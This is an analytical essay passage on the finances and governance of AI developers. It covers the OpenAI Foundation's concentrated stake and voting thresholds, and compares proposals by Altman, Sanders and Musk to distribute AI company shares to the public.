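Most advisers would tell a charity not to keep nearly all its wealth in one company. Professional investors also worry about this. Thrive offered to buy OpenAI employees' shares in 2023, but by August 2026 it was selling part of its OpenAI stake, after one of its funds had grown to about $3.7 billion on investments that included OpenAI and SpaceX. *Thrive Capital's first investor letter* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how completely OpenAI had come to define the firm.

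Selling shares would also make safety decisions easier for a charity that controls an AI developer. If the OpenAI Foundation sold half of its $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and invested the money elsewhere, a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the foundation about $9.7 billion instead of $16.7 billion. The foundation could also keep making grants if OpenAI failed.

Selling would not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, which comes from its special stock. But it would make it easier for other shareholders to remove some of those directors, which takes two thirds of the vote. Assuming that each share has one vote and the Foundation votes against the removal, the support needed is:

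required portion of the other votes = (2 ÷ 3) ÷ (1 − *s*)

With 22.3% of the votes, the Foundation can be outvoted only if about 86% of the other votes go against it. With 11%, 75% would be enough. That is still a large share, but a few large investors could get much closer to it.

A charity whose power came only from ordinary shares would lose votes with each sale, so it might have to choose between a safe endowment and control of the company. Supervoting shares partly solve this problem, because the charity can sell its ordinary shares first.

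The riskiness of the shares may also be a reason to keep them. If OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, AI will probably be changing society very quickly, and money to deal with the consequences will be most useful then. If OpenAI does badly because AI progress has stalled, the Foundation will have less money but perhaps also fewer AI problems to solve. This argument applies to the Foundation's spending on AI resilience but not to its health grants, because people with Alzheimer's disease need research whether or not OpenAI succeeds.

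The argument also fails if OpenAI does badly for some other reason. A competitor could overtake it with a more dangerous model, leaving the Foundation poor just when its money was most needed. Holding shares in several AI developers would protect the Foundation better against that outcome.

### Giving shares to the public

Executives and companies can also give shares to owners other than charities. In 2026 Altman, Senator Bernie Sanders and Musk each proposed giving shares to the American public. The table compares their proposals, using a US population of about 340 million for the first two.

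| | Altman | Sanders | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public would get | 5% of OpenAI and, he hopes, of other AI developers | 50% of the largest AI companies | One SpaceX share for each child |
| Estimated value | $42.6 billion for OpenAI alone | $7 trillion | About $10.7 billion |
| Value per recipient | About $125 | About $20,600 | About $146 |
| Would the companies have to take part? | No | Yes | No |
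| Who would control the shares | Undecided | A seven-member federal commission | Not announced |

#### Altman's 5%

The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) describes a plan for the government to hold the shares through a new public wealth fund. Altman raised the idea with President Donald Trump and members of the cabinet, and also spoke to Sanders. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would join, according to Tom's Hardware.

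The plan would probably need an act of Congress, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out. The plan would give the government a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If a restriction cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the public fund would lose about $4.3 billion.

The government already has this conflict, because it taxes company profits and so gains when AI companies do well. Direct ownership would make the gain more obvious and tie it to particular companies. That could give the government a reason to favour the developers it partly owned over newer competitors.

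Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. When the news came out, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Fortune (2026) observed that giving away a small stake before a public offering would cost OpenAI relatively little and earn it a lot of political goodwill. A gift can help the public even if the giver has selfish reasons, but $125 per person would replace little of the income from a lost job.

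#### Sanders's stock levy

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, which companies would pay in stock. The president would nominate the members of a commission from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would use its voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

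Like the OpenAI Foundation, the commission would have power over AI developers and a very large financial interest in them. Sanders's office expects the fund to pay a yearly dividend of 5%, or more than $1,000 per person. If safety rules cut the value of all the companies by 10%, each person would receive about $100 less a year, and voters might blame the commission.

Voters also have to live with the harm AI does, so they have a better reason than most investors to accept a smaller dividend. The commission would answer to elected politicians, while the Foundation's directors choose their own successors. But the commission would answer only to Americans, and OpenAI's charity is supposed to benefit everyone.

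The levy could make it harder for new companies to raise money. Newsday (2026) reported that it would apply to any company that reached $200 million in annual AI sales. If a start-up was worth $10 billion when it reached that threshold, its investors would be left with shares worth $5 billion. They would expect this and pay less for shares from the beginning. Some companies might also try to keep their sales just below the threshold.

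Supporters can reply that investors would still keep half of a company that might become enormously valuable. People who want to share the wealth without public ownership have suggested a tax on profits or on the use of AI models. Either tax would raise money without giving the government votes, so it would not satisfy people who want the public to have a say in how companies develop AI.

#### Musk's gift to children

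Musk made his pledge on October 19, the day after Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund. He had replied to Anthropic, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public." Chapman (2026) calculated the pledge's value in *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company*, using SpaceX's closing price of $146.03 and about 73 million American children.

If people receive shares directly, no fund manager can delay spending the money or use it to gain influence. But the votes are then spread so widely that they have little influence. If every child received one voting share, the families of about 73 million children would have to act together to use their combined vote, so they would pose little threat to Musk. A charity that held the same shares could vote them as a block.

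Musk promised to hand over the SpaceX shares in 2027. He did not explain how, though he thanked an investor who had helped create Trump Accounts. Musk's own charity had more than $14 billion in assets but had reportedly missed its minimum payout for four years (Deutscher, 2026, *Elon Musk, Anthropic pledge to give away billions of dollars in shares*).
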